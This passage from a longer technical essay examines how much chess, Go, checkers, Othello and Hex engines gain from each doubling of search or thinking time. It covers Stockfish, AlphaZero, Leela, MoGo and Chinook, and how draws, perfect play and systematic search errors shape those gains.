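Blass is therefore probably close to right about today's best engines in long games from ordinary openings, where results have little room to improve. But these engines can still find better moves. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 wins four times as many game pairs as it loses against version 17, and that version 19 wins more than three times as many as it loses against version 18. A ratio of three to one is about 48 normalized points if every decisive pair ends 1.5–0.5, which is slightly less than Stockfish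 14 gained from each doubling in the slower games.

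## AlphaZero and later self-taught chess engines

The engines in the matches so far use alpha-beta search, and the modern ones examine up to millions of positions per second. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, examines about a thousand times fewer than Stockfish. It descends from the Go program AlphaGo Zero and learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) claimed that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. If so, part of the flattening in the earlier matches may come from alpha-beta search rather than from chess itself.

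### A large network and a small search

In 2017 AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second on four specialized chips, while Stockfish searched 70 million on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero does far more computation on each position because it evaluates them with a large neural network. The network estimates the expected result of the game and gives each legal move a probability, which is higher for more promising moves.

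These probabilities steer AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule for a smaller engine of the same type. The program again picks the move with the highest value, but the formula now includes the network's probability for the move:

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), and P is the network's probability for the move. As before, n and N are the numbers of samples of the move and of the parent position. Braun set the constant c to 1.5 during training.

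Suppose the network gives its top move a probability of 60%, and the search scores that move 0.2 higher than the provisional value it gives untried moves. If the top move gets nearly all the samples, a move with a probability of 1% gets its first sample after about 285 others, and a move with a probability of 0.1% after about 19,000. The engine therefore spends little time on bad moves, but if the network gives a good move a very low probability, the engine's thinking time may have to be doubled many times before it samples that move.

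The two kinds of search also combine evaluations differently. Alpha-beta search passes the evaluation of a single final position up to the current one, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of all the positions it has examined after a move. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel out. Averaging helps less if the network makes the same mistake across those positions.

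It is still unclear whether AlphaZero or Stockfish should gain more from a doubling. A good network already captures much of what a short search would find, which leaves less for extra time to add, but it also directs that time to the moves that matter. The engines also start from very different search sizes. In 40 milliseconds, AlphaZero searched about 3,200 positions and Stockfish 2.8 million. Houdini 3 gained about 300 points from a doubling at 2,000 nodes and about 80 at 4 million, so AlphaZero's curve may be steeper partly because it starts with so few positions.

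### The graph of 2017

Silver and colleagues plotted the ratings of AlphaZero and Stockfish against thinking time per move, setting Stockfish's rating at 40 milliseconds to zero. AlphaZero's rating rose more steeply with thinking time than Stockfish's did. In shogi (Japanese chess), it also rose more steeply than that of its opponent, the program Elmo. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for these games.

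They published the curves without a table of values, and readers disagreed about where the chess curve ends. *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480* (Cscuile, 2018) puts the end at 10 seconds per move, or 800,000 positions. Graham Jones replied that it was close to 5 million positions, or about a minute.

The preprint does report a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 Elo, with a 95% range of about 68 to 134. Critics soon argued that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. Their objections also matter for the graph, because anything that stopped Stockfish from using long thinking times well would have flattened its curve.

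### The objections to the match

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a comment that Pineta copied to a chess forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He objected to Stockfish's settings and to the fixed minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making the engine recognize critical moments and spend more time on them, which it can't do when the time per move is fixed. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported the same objection from another critic, who noted that competitions normally give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game.

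In the forum thread *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11* (2020), Guenther Simon complained that in time-odds games played on a clock, the engine with half the time sometimes uses more time than its opponent on the few moves that decide the game. He preferred a fixed time per move, and found a gain of about 160 points when he doubled Stockfish's time from a quarter to half a second. Another participant replied that managing the clock is part of an engine's strength.

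Critics also thought that Stockfish had too little memory. It stores positions it has already analyzed, and in 2017 its 64 threads shared one gigabyte for them. When the memory fills up, the engine has to overwrite earlier results, which hurts its play more the longer it thinks.

In *AlphaZero Chess test*, Strangmüller, posting as fastgm, tested how much extra memory helps Stockfish 8 at one minute per move. A copy with 16 gigabytes scored 51 out of 100 against a copy with half a gigabyte, winning three games, losing one and drawing the rest. That is a gain of 7 Elo, with a range of about −7 to +21. A reply pointed out that his older computer was slower than DeepMind's, so it filled the memory less quickly. Even so, lack of memory is unlikely to account for AlphaZero's lead of 100 Elo over Stockfish.

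### AlphaZero with a tenth of the time

A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a new match under conditions closer to those of a computer championship.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the TCEC |
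| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, and it won a match played from the openings of the 2016 TCEC championship. These wins refuted the claim that the conditions alone had produced the 2017 result. They don't show how much the conditions had contributed, because the fall from 100 to 52 points may equally come from the longer thinking time and the draws that go with it.

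In the time-odds matches, Stockfish kept its full three hours and AlphaZero got less. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. But the factor of ten depends on the hardware. Stockfish can't use AlphaZero's chips, and AlphaZero was built for those chips, not ordinary processors, so there is no neutral way to compare their thinking times.

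The result also puts an upper limit on how much AlphaZero gained from extra time. It led by 52 Elo with full time and was still ahead with a tenth of it, so the 3.3 doublings in between added less than 52 points, or under 16 per doubling. Allowing for sampling error in the 1,000-game match raises the limit only to about 18. At these long thinking times, AlphaZero gained about as little per doubling in chess as Stockfish 14, which gained 12 points from its last doubling with balanced openings.

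In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo with full time and 46% with a hundredth of the time. If we ignore the few draws, it went from 28 Elo points behind to 406 ahead over 6.6 doublings, or about 65 per doubling. AlphaZero uses the same algorithm and network design in chess and shogi. Much of the difference in gain per doubling between the two games probably comes from draw compression, which Silver and colleagues also mention. Draws made up 72 of the 100 chess games in the 2017 match but only 2 of the 100 shogi games.

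### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so later measurements come mostly from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principle. Testers usually double the number of nodes it searches rather than its thinking time.

In August 2018 Cscuile found that one of Leela's networks gained only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. AlphaZero would search that many in about five seconds, and Jones read the 2017 graph as showing that it kept improving up to more than ten times that number. Participants suggested several explanations, including weak endgame play and a rule that cut the search short. One had noticed that Leela settled on a move within five seconds and didn't change it even after several minutes. After he installed newer versions of the program and network, it sometimes changed its choice after a minute or two. This is only his impression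 from analyzing games, but it suggests that the small gains were due to that version of Leela rather than to chess itself.

In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni (2021) compared Leela with Stockfish 13 on a single rating scale, using more than 110,000 games in total. He anchored the scale to the older engine Fruit 2.2.1, which was rated 2830 on a list calibrated against human players. Leela's rating was above 2200 with one node per move and around 3000 with 100 nodes, a gain of about 120 points per doubling. Its rating rose faster than Stockfish's at first but barely increased beyond 10,000 nodes. Meloni's hardware limited Leela to 100,000 nodes, whereas he tested Stockfish at up to 256 million.

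Leela did not keep AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish. In *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, last updated in March 2024, the tester gave Stockfish half Leela's thinking time to make up for Stockfish's fast processor. Stockfish still finished first, 14 points ahead of the best Leela network.

### Chess without search

When Leela is limited to one node per move, it plays the move its network prefers in the current position, without examining any reply. Mike tested this setup against Stockfish 10 in *Leela vs Stockfish* (2019). Leela won all 55 games when Stockfish also had one node per move. When Stockfish had 750, Leela scored 48.5 out of 53, a lead of about 410 Elo.

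In 2024 Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves, using positions from 10 million games. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess without any search. That rating can't be compared with Meloni's because the two come from different rating pools.

A network of this kind has already learned much of what an older engine had to find by searching during the game. On Meloni's scale, Stockfish 13 needed about 5,000 nodes per move to reach 2220, roughly Leela's rating with one node per move. Search still adds a great deal of strength, as Braun's results show over a wider range than Meloni could test.

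### Braun's engine at 100,000 searches per move

Braun wanted to find out how strong a self-taught engine could become on limited hardware. He trained a network with 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. He played it against Stockfish 13 at fixed node counts, with 100 games per match, and took Stockfish's ratings from Meloni's graph. The last column gives the average gain per doubling from the row above, treating play without search as a search of one position.

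| Searches per move | Rating | 95% range | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | 1,608 to 1,710 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400 to 2,512 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875 to 2,977 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065 to 3,163 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206 to 3,297 | 41 |

The last tenfold increase gained only 137 points, with a margin of error of about 67. The drop from 141 to 57 points per doubling is too large to be chance, but the drop from 57 to 41 could be chance. That second drop nearly disappears when the gains are each measured against a single opponent. Against Stockfish with 50,000 nodes, going from 1,000 to 10,000 searches raised the engine's score from 45% to 65%, a gain of about 43 points per doubling. Against Stockfish with 100,000 nodes, going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches raised it from 52% to 70%, or about 40 points per doubling.

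The largest searches also had a small handicap. To save time, Braun had the engine follow 16 lines at once at 100,000 searches and 4 at 10,000, so it chose each line without knowing the results of the others. He estimated that each doubling of the number of lines lowered the rating by about 6 points, with a margin of error almost as large. Correcting for this would raise the gain between 10,000 and 100,000 searches by about 4 points per doubling of searches.

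### Level of play or quality of network?

Braun also trained a smaller network, about one-thirteenth the size of the full one, to imitate the stored results of the full network's games. Increasing the number of searches from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the smaller network's rating from 2,697 to 2,873. This gain of 176 points works out to 53 per doubling, compared with 137 for the full network.

If gains shrink because play is approaching perfection, the weaker network should gain more. But the margin of error on the 176 points is about 80, so the two gains may well be equal. Comparing engines at similar ratings is more informative. The Stockfish 13 figures are those Braun read from Meloni's graph.

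| Engine | Rating range | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13 | 2,470 to 2,960 | 211 |
| Braun's full network | 2,456 to 2,925 | 141 |
| Braun's small network | 2,697 to 2,873 | 53 |
| Stockfish 13 | 3,100 to 3,230 | 130 |
| Braun's full network | 3,114 to 3,251 | 41 |

An engine's playing strength evidently does not determine how much it gains from a doubling of thinking time. At similar ratings, the small network gained about a third as much per doubling as the full one, and the full network gained about a third as much as Stockfish at ratings above 3,100. Errors in the Stockfish ratings could shift these figures, but hardly by a factor of three.

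For engines of AlphaZero's type, the gain from doubling seems to depend more on how much search the engine has already done than on how strong it is. The small network needed at least 10,000 searches to reach a level that the full one reached with fewer than 1,000, so at that level it was much further along its curve of strength against search. Increasing the search from one position to 100 added about 800 points to both Leela and Braun's full network, even though Leela was more than 500 points stronger throughout. In these tests, a better network made the engine stronger at every amount of search but left the gain from extra search much the same.

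Direct matches suggest that a better network may gain slightly more from search. Braun had an earlier small network play its larger teacher with equal numbers of searches. The small network trailed by 176 points at 25 searches and by 258 at 250, so the teacher gained about 25 points more per doubling. Meloni found a similar pattern when he switched off Stockfish 13's neural network. The older hand-written evaluation was just as good below about 700 nodes per move, but at 64 million nodes it was about 100 points weaker and needed 16 times as many nodes to catch up.

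Braun estimates that Stockfish 13, given enough nodes, reaches about 400 points more on the same scale. His curve therefore flattens mainly because of the limits of his own engine's network and search, rather than a limit on how well chess can be played.

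## Go engines from MoGo to KataGo

In the Stockfish tests, draws accounted for more than half of the apparent decline in the gain per doubling. Draws are rare in Go because White, who moves second, receives compensation called komi, which is usually a fractional number of points such as 7.5. Since the score on the board is a whole number, a fractional komi makes a tie impossible. An engine's score is then its share of wins, and draws can't explain any decline in the gain per doubling.

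The exception is nearly perfect play. With a fixed komi, the same colour always wins under perfect play, so two perfect engines that swap colours win one game each, which gives the same score as two draws. Don Dailey, who organized large tests of Go programs in the 2000s, saw this on a 5×5 board, where a perfect Black wins all 25 points. He set the komi at 24.5 and had his program Lazarus play GNU Go, a free program of the older, knowledge-based kind. With about a million samples per move (also called simulations or playouts), Lazarus won all 25 games with Black and lost all 25 with White. Its score of 50% could rise only if GNU Go made mistakes with Black. On the full 19×19 board, the programs of that time were nowhere near perfect play.

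### MoGo against itself

MoGo was one of the first strong programs to use Monte Carlo tree search. In *The Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Planning*, Gelly, Hoock and colleagues (2008) reported that a copy with twice the time won about 63% of its 9×9 games against the original, a gain of 92 Elo. Against an earlier release of MoGo, the program won 51.1% of its games with 10 seconds of computation, 62.0% with 20 and 74.4% with 40. The two doublings therefore gained 77 and 100 Elo, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the second gain was larger. Gelly and colleagues called the method "fully scalable" and treated 63% as a general figure.

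Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers found that it was not. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) gave two copies of MoGo a fixed number of simulations per move, with one copy getting twice as many as the other.

| Simulations per move | Score on 9×9 | Gain in Elo | Score on 19×19 | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
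| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

Between the first and last rows, the starting thinking time doubles eight times, and the rating gain from one further doubling falls by half on the small board and by 85% on the large one. Draws can't explain any of this decline, so the gain from each doubling really does shrink in Go.

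The 2008 figure is consistent with the table. Programs of this type ran roughly 10,000 simulations a second on 9×9, or about 100,000 in ten seconds. Interpolating between the last two rows gives a gain of about 92 points at 100,000 simulations, equivalent to a 63% score. The gain per doubling probably shrinks as the number of simulations grows, although the 2008 figure looked like a constant.

Bourki and colleagues give margins for their scores but not the number of games. The widest margin, 1.7 percentage points, is for the 58.5% score on the large board. If that margin is a standard error, the score comes from about 840 games, and the true gain is probably between 36 and 84 Elo. Even 84 Elo is far below the 243 in the row above.

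They found the same decline in Havannah, a board game in which players try to connect edges and corners or form a ring. With fast simulations, the gain from doubling fell from 136 Elo at 50 simulations per move to 34 at 10,000. With slower simulations, which made the program stronger overall, it fell from 95 to 14 by 5,000. The 14-point gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### MoGo against other programs

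Self-play may exaggerate these gains, a doubt that Heinz raised about chess but could not settle. Dailey's largest study allows a partial test. It rated MoGo on 9×9 at many levels, each with twice as many playouts as the one below, in a pool that also contained other programs. Rémi Coulom, the author of the Go program Crazy Stone, suspected that playing against close relatives distorted the ratings. To check, Dailey played up to 500 games at each level against GNU Go alone, and McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, passed the results on to GNU Go's developers. The ratings for the higher levels come from topazg, in *Computer are strong?!*, a forum discussion of the same study. Together they give these average gains per doubling:

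| Playouts per move | Gain in the mixed pool | Gain against GNU Go alone |
|---|---|---|
| 128 to 2,048 | 266 | 203 |
| 2,048 to 65,536 | 144 | 101 |
| 65,536 to 524,288 | 96 | |
| 524,288 to 4.2 million | 67 | |

The playout counts for the lower levels come from repeatedly halving 65,536, the count that matches topazg's first rating. On the mixed-pool curve, the first doubling gained 405 points and the last gained 66. The early decline is far too large to be noise, but the difference between 96 and 67 is about as large as its margin of error if each level played around 500 games. topazg had expected the curve to level off sooner, but saw clear flattening only beyond about seven minutes per move.

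Each doubling gained MoGo about 30% less against GNU Go than in the pool, in the range where the match against GNU Go was reasonably close. Dailey had expected some distortion but was surprised by how much there was. He ran GNU Go at level 10 in the new test and at level 8 in the study, and level 8 turned out to be slightly stronger. This difference shifts all of MoGo's ratings by a similar amount, so it hardly affects the gains.

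Self-play seems to exaggerate the gain much more on the full board. Gelly tested MoGo against GNU Go on that board and found them about equal when MoGo had a million simulations for the whole game. MoGo won 61% of 120 games with two million simulations, 79% of 400 with four million, and 84% of 386 with eight million. The last score corresponds to a lead of 287 Elo after three doublings, or 96 per doubling. If MoGo made about 120 moves per game, it used between 8,000 and 67,000 simulations per move. In the self-play table, a doubling in the middle of that range gained 243 Elo.

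The ratio of two and a half is only approximate because the versions of MoGo were different. But a large part of the steep early gains on 19×19 evidently came from beating a copy with the same weaknesses. A copy that searches slightly further along the same lines can exploit the other's mistakes very reliably, but much of that skill is useless against a program that plays differently.

### Fuego's limit

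Researchers who wanted to run Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, on an IBM supercomputer first measured how much it gained from extra thinking time on a single core. They played two copies against each other on the full board, giving one twice as much time per game, and ran 1,000 games per experiment. Each doubling gained less than the one before. An exponential curve fitted to the gains levelled off well below expert human play.

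The limit came from Fuego rather than from the game itself. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen, running on one four-core computer, beat Fuego on ten eight-core machines and MoGo on twenty 32-core machines. Zen had a twentieth of Fuego's cores and less than a hundredth of MoGo's. Its opponents' cores were spread across separate machines, which work together poorly. Zen's disadvantage in effective thinking time was therefore smaller than those fractions suggest, but its better design still outweighed the extra hardware.

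### AlphaGo and its successors

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks in 2016, and it also had a version that ran on many machines. That version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of 210 Elo. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) compares this with ELF OpenGo, a later open-source program of AlphaZero's type, which scores 77% against itself when given four times its opponent's thinking time. Each doubling is therefore worth about 105 Elo, and AlphaGo gained no more from its large cluster than it would have from two doublings of thinking time. This is probably because a single machine held the search tree, while the others only evaluated positions for it.

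Counting processors is therefore a poor way to measure the value of a doubling. In an earlier, extreme case, Gelly and colleagues let 43 machines search separately and averaged the results only at the end. The cluster won 59% of its games against one machine, a smaller gain than a single machine got from twice the time.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and, unlike its predecessor, trained its network entirely on games against itself. The network learned to imitate the moves its search chose, which were usually much stronger than the moves the network picked without search. Search clearly still added strength to a very good network, but comparing play with and without search doesn't show how much any particular doubling of thinking time adds.

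*The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, a forum post, reports a test in which the commercial program Crazy Stone Deep Learning played itself at 10 seconds against 5, once on a phone and once on a PC about ten to twelve times as fast. The copy with more time won 58 of 80 games on the phone and 56 of 80 on the PC, gains of 168 and 147 Elo. The gains were almost the same even though the PC's extra speed was equivalent to more than three doublings of thinking time. With only 80 games in each match, however, the plausible range for the gain is about 90 to 270 Elo on the phone and 70 to 240 on the PC, so the real gain could have halved between the two without the test detecting it.

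The tester thought that diminishing returns were less evident in Elo than in chess, but that they appeared when he used Go's own ranks. He put the program at about 3 dan on the phone and 6 dan on the PC (dan are the ranks of strong players, and higher is better). The European Go Federation's rating formula resembles Elo's, but its constants change with strength, so that one rank makes a larger difference to winning chances near the top. The same number of Elo points is therefore a smaller fraction of a rank for a stronger player, and gains from doubling the thinking time can stay constant in Elo while shrinking in ranks, even without draws.

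The available figure for KataGo, a strong open-source engine, is a rule of thumb. A participant in *How many playouts did KataGo typically get during that amount of time* estimated that doubling the speed is worth "easily more than 100 Elo". He was explaining why small differences in hardware and settings can decide a match between KataGo and ELF. He gave no match results, but his estimate is close to the value for ELF OpenGo. The value of a doubling may differ between networks, as it did in Braun's chess experiments, and volunteers are still helping to train KataGo, which released another large, very strong network in April 2026.

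Both neural-network gains above 100 points per doubling come from programs far stronger than MoGo, which gained 78 points or fewer from its last measured doubling. If diminishing returns depended only on strength of play, it would be hard to explain why these stronger programs gained more.

### Small boards and large boards

A 9×9 board has 81 points and a full board has 361, so programs should approach perfect play much sooner on the smaller board. If the gains from doubling thinking time shrink because play is nearly perfect, they should also shrink sooner on 9×9.

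On the smallest boards, the gain from each doubling shrinks as the number of playouts grows. Besides the 5×5 games, Dailey had Lazarus play GNU Go on 7×7 with a komi of 8.5. From 32,000 playouts per move upwards, Lazarus won all 128 of its games with Black, so it could gain rating only from its games with White. Its score with White rose from 17% at 32,000 playouts to 85% at a million. Converted from the total scores, its average gain fell from about 100 Elo per doubling below 32,000 playouts to about 60 between 32,000 and 512,000. On 9×9, the average gain stayed near 120 or 130 over the same ranges, but the figure for 512,000 playouts depends on only 15 games.

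Experiments with clusters also seem to support the idea of a ceiling. Bourki and colleagues played 32 machines against smaller numbers of machines running the same program.

| Machines | Score on 9×9 | Score on 19×19 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 against 1 | 75.9% | 95.1% |
| 32 against 4 | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| 32 against 8 | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| 32 against 16 | 52.0% | 63.2% |

The five doublings gained an average of 40 Elo each on 9×9 and 103 on 19×19. The last doubling gained almost nothing on 9×9, but on 19×19 it still gained about as much as doubling the time on a single computer. Part of the difference may come from the cluster rather than the game, if the machines duplicated more of each other's work on the smaller board.

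Search also progresses more slowly on 19×19, which is a simpler reason to expect the curve to flatten later there. A playout takes about 4.5 times as long as on 9×9, in proportion to the number of points, and the program has several times as many moves to compare at each turn. After the same thinking time, its search is therefore at an earlier stage, so the 19×19 curve would be steeper even if perfect play did not affect the shape of either curve.

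The self-play table contradicts a pure ceiling explanation more directly. At 256,000 simulations, a doubling gained 60 points on 19×19 and 78 on 9×9. These gains may be equal within the margin of error, but a program close to perfect play on 9×9 and far from it on 19×19 should have gained much more on 19×19. MoGo was far from perfect on 19×19. Gelly and colleagues wrote in 2008 that moderate human players were still much better than the best Go programs. Against GNU Go, the gains per doubling were also nearly the same, at 101 points on 9×9 and 96 on 19×19.

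The ceiling of perfect play explains the flattening on 5×5 and probably on 7×7, and it may contribute on 9×9. On the full board, MoGo and Fuego gained less from each successive doubling while still very far from perfect play, so something in the programs must have caused the decline.

### Mistakes that more search does not correct

A program can misjudge a type of position so badly that it makes the same mistake however long it searches. Bourki and colleagues showed this with the capturing race, or semeai, in which two neighbouring groups of stones can each survive only by capturing the other. The group with more liberties (empty points next to it) usually wins, so beginners learn to judge these races by counting liberties.

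The researchers tested MoGo on two positions, running each test at least 1,000 times. In the first, Black has to play in the race at once, and MoGo chose a correct move in 32% of runs with 1,000 simulations. In the second, Black is two liberties ahead and has already won the race, so the correct move is to play elsewhere. Increasing the simulations from 1,000 to 30,000 reduced the share of runs in which MoGo did so from 100% to 58%.

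The error comes from the playouts, whose nearly random moves often lose a capturing race that any player would win. The program then rates a safe position as dangerous, and extra simulations reinforce the wrong estimate.

Bourki and colleagues gave MoGo a module that solved capturing races correctly, but none of the versions they tried scored more than 50% against the ordinary MoGo. One version gave extra credit to the moves the module recommended, which raised the share of correct moves in the first position from 32% to 79%. In the second position, that version still chose a correct move only 51% of the time with 30,000 simulations. Another version discarded every playout that contradicted the module, and it never found a correct move in the second position. The remaining playouts had the right winner, but they could still include wasted moves by Black in the race, so the program did not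 learn that it could safely play elsewhere.

Positions with several separate fights are harder still. Suppose White has two groups, each perfectly safe if White answers every attack, and Black wins the game if either one dies. If each group dies in 30% of the random playouts, Black wins 51% of them, since both groups survive in only 49%. A program playing Black would therefore rate itself slightly ahead, even though it loses if White answers correctly.

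The search can find that White's groups are safe only if its tree contains White's correct answers to the attacks. If Black has three attacking moves against each of two groups, the moves can be interleaved in 20 ways. With a third group, there are 1,680. While the tree resolves one fight, the playouts still evaluate the others and overestimate Black's chances. Fuego lost a 9×9 game to the professional Chou Ping-Chiang in this way, still overestimating its chances after White already had two safe groups.

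*Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search* tested ten leading Go programs of 2012 and 2013 on positions with two safe groups and on seki, in which neither of two opposing groups can capture the other without being captured itself. A few of the best programs solved most of the positions, apparently because their playouts handled the fights correctly. The positions were difficult to solve by searching the whole board, and more thinking time did not correct the mistakes that better programs avoided.

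A shortcut called RAVE, which judges a move partly by the playouts in which it came later in the game, made this problem worse in some programs. RAVE saves a lot of time because most good moves stay good for a while. But Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, found a position where White's only good move works only if White plays it immediately. White lost every playout in which the move came later, so RAVE gave it a very low value and Fuego did not find it. Bourki and colleagues chose their capturing races partly to show that RAVE is not the only cause of such failures, and MoGo failed in them even without RAVE.

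Mistakes of this kind would flatten a rating curve in the way the experiments show. At first, extra time removes errors that come from too few samples, and the gains are large. After that, results depend more and more on positions that both copies misjudge, where extra time helps little. Against a different kind of program, the win rate should level off below 100%, because the opponent can still win when such a position arises. Hideki Kato reported such a plateau when his tree-search program played GNU Go with more and more simulations. But the test positions were chosen because programs fail in them, so they show that the mistakes persist but not how often such positions decide ordinary games. The share of the flattening that these mistakes cause is therefore unknown.

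In theory, a Monte Carlo tree search can recover from any such mistake. It will find perfect play if it eventually includes every legal sequence, scores finished games correctly and never stops sampling any unrefuted move, but this can take a very long time. Suppose a move has won 60% of a million simulations when the search finds a reply that refutes it completely. If the next best move wins 50%, the program needs another 200,000 simulations, all of them losses, before the average falls far enough for it to switch. The same delay can occur at every level of the tree, and in the worst case the total number of simulations grows faster than any ordinary exponential. Improvement this slow would not be visible on a graph covering ten or fifteen doublings.

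## Checkers, Othello, Hex and Fog of War chess

On the full Go board, MoGo and Fuego gained less from each successive doubling while still far from perfect play. Checkers, Othello and small-board Hex are simpler games, in which programs can play perfectly or nearly so. In the 1990s researchers reported diminishing returns in checkers and Othello, while chess programs such as Belle still seemed to gain a constant amount from each additional ply.

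### Chinook in checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. In 1992 it challenged the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and lost with two wins, four losses and 33 draws. After the match, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argued in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that additional search eventually stops being worth the computing time, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They called their evidence anecdotal.

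In matches between two copies of Chinook, one copy searched two plies deeper than the other, in pairings from 7 plies against 5 to 21 against 19. Here too, the extra depth helped less as both copies searched deeper. ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* even claims that Chinook played better at 19 plies than at 21 or 23.

Martin Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, recalled that these matches had 40 games each, with an error of 5 or 6 percentage points. That error fits the standard error of a close match in which half the games are draws. A deeper copy with a true score of 55% would still finish below 50% almost one time in five, so Chinook may not have played worse at greater depth. Fierz then played much longer matches with his own checkers program and found the same decline, this time statistically significant, but he posted no scores.

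He thought the cause was specific to checkers. A player who can capture must do so, which clears the board quickly, and the programs have databases that give the exact result of every position with few pieces. By 1996 Chinook's databases covered all 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces, according to *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996). Schaeffer reports in *Checkers* that a three-minute search from the starting position could already reach the smaller databases of about 1991.

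Deeper search therefore makes a mistake less likely on each move and also shortens the part of the game in which mistakes are possible, because the program's search reaches the databases earlier in the game. Fierz estimated that ten extra plies might cut the number of moves on which a program can make a mistake from 100 to 90 in chess, but from 20 to 10 or fewer in checkers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the shallower copy makes a losing mistake on 4% of its moves and the deeper copy on 2%, that the first mistake decides the game, and that games without a mistake are drawn. The deeper copy scores 66% if each side has 60 moves on which to go wrong, 62% with 20 and 58% with 10. Its gain falls from about 119 Elo to 54, even though it makes losing mistakes half as often as its opponent in every case. In this model, a game is drawn only when neither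 side makes a losing mistake, so a checkers match can't separate the effect of draws from the effect of approaching perfect play.

Chinook's handling of draws may have reduced its gains further. In eight of its 32 games at the 1990 U.S. Open, it reported by move 10 that the game was a draw. It won two of these because its opponents couldn't see as far ahead, but in the other six it did nothing to make the draw difficult for them. A program that searches deeper finds more of these draws, and if it treats them all alike, it may give a weaker opponent an easy game. Schaeffer later had Chinook prefer the draws that looked more favourable to it.

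Chinook also made errors that more search would not fix. In its only loss to Tinsley in a 1990 exhibition match, it made the decisive mistake on move 10 and did not detect the danger until 34 plies later. By 1996 it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, searching at least 19 plies on average. Yet Schaeffer and Lake knew of a class of positions that even a 50-ply search could not resolve. A little more search would rarely help in those positions, as with the capturing races that MoGo misjudged.

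### Othello, and Heinz's objection

Draws are much less common in Othello, so they are unlikely to explain a large decline. Each move fills one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, so a game lasts at most 60 moves and a deep search soon reaches the end. Heinz lists self-play experiments by Lee and Mahajan with their program Bill, and by Brockington and colleagues with Keyano. In Brockington's matches, one copy of Keyano searched one or two plies deeper than the other, at depths of up to about 11 plies.

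The gains in Othello seemed to shrink as they did in checkers, and Junghanns and colleagues tried to explain why chess appeared different. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, proposed one model of search and knowledge for all three games, and also considered the apparently linear gains in chess misleading.

Heinz (2000), in *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, denied any contrast between the games. He applied the same error analysis to the published results in all three and found that none of the experiments demonstrated diminishing returns with statistical confidence. He estimated that just to demonstrate them would take 400 games per program version.

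Heinz's objection is stronger for Othello than for checkers, because his formula greatly overstates the error when most games are drawn, and Othello has few draws. If a copy of Chinook won 15% of its games, drew 80% and lost 5%, the standard error over 40 games would be 3.4 percentage points, not the 7.9 that the formula gives. The checkers results may therefore have been better evidence than Heinz allowed, and Fierz's longer matches support them.

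### Measuring Hex programs against perfect play

Hex avoids both difficulties. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Exactly one player can do this, so there are no draws. The first player wins with perfect play, so two perfect programs that swap colours split their games, as in Go. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so an experimenter can measure how far another program is from perfect play.

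In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones used this to study how playing strength grows with training compute. He trained about 200 neural networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had each pair trained on the same board size play 1,024 games, with each version playing each colour in half of them.

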